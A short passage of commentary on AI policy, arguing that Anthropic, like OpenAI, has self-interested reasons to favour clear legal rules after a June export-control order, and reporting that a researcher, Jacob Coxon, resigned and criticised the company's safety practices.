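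Anthropic has selfish reasons too. After the export-control order in June, clear legal rules might suit it better than unpredictable ones. The capture argument also applies to it as much as to OpenAI, since both are large incumbents. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and publicly criticised the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns.
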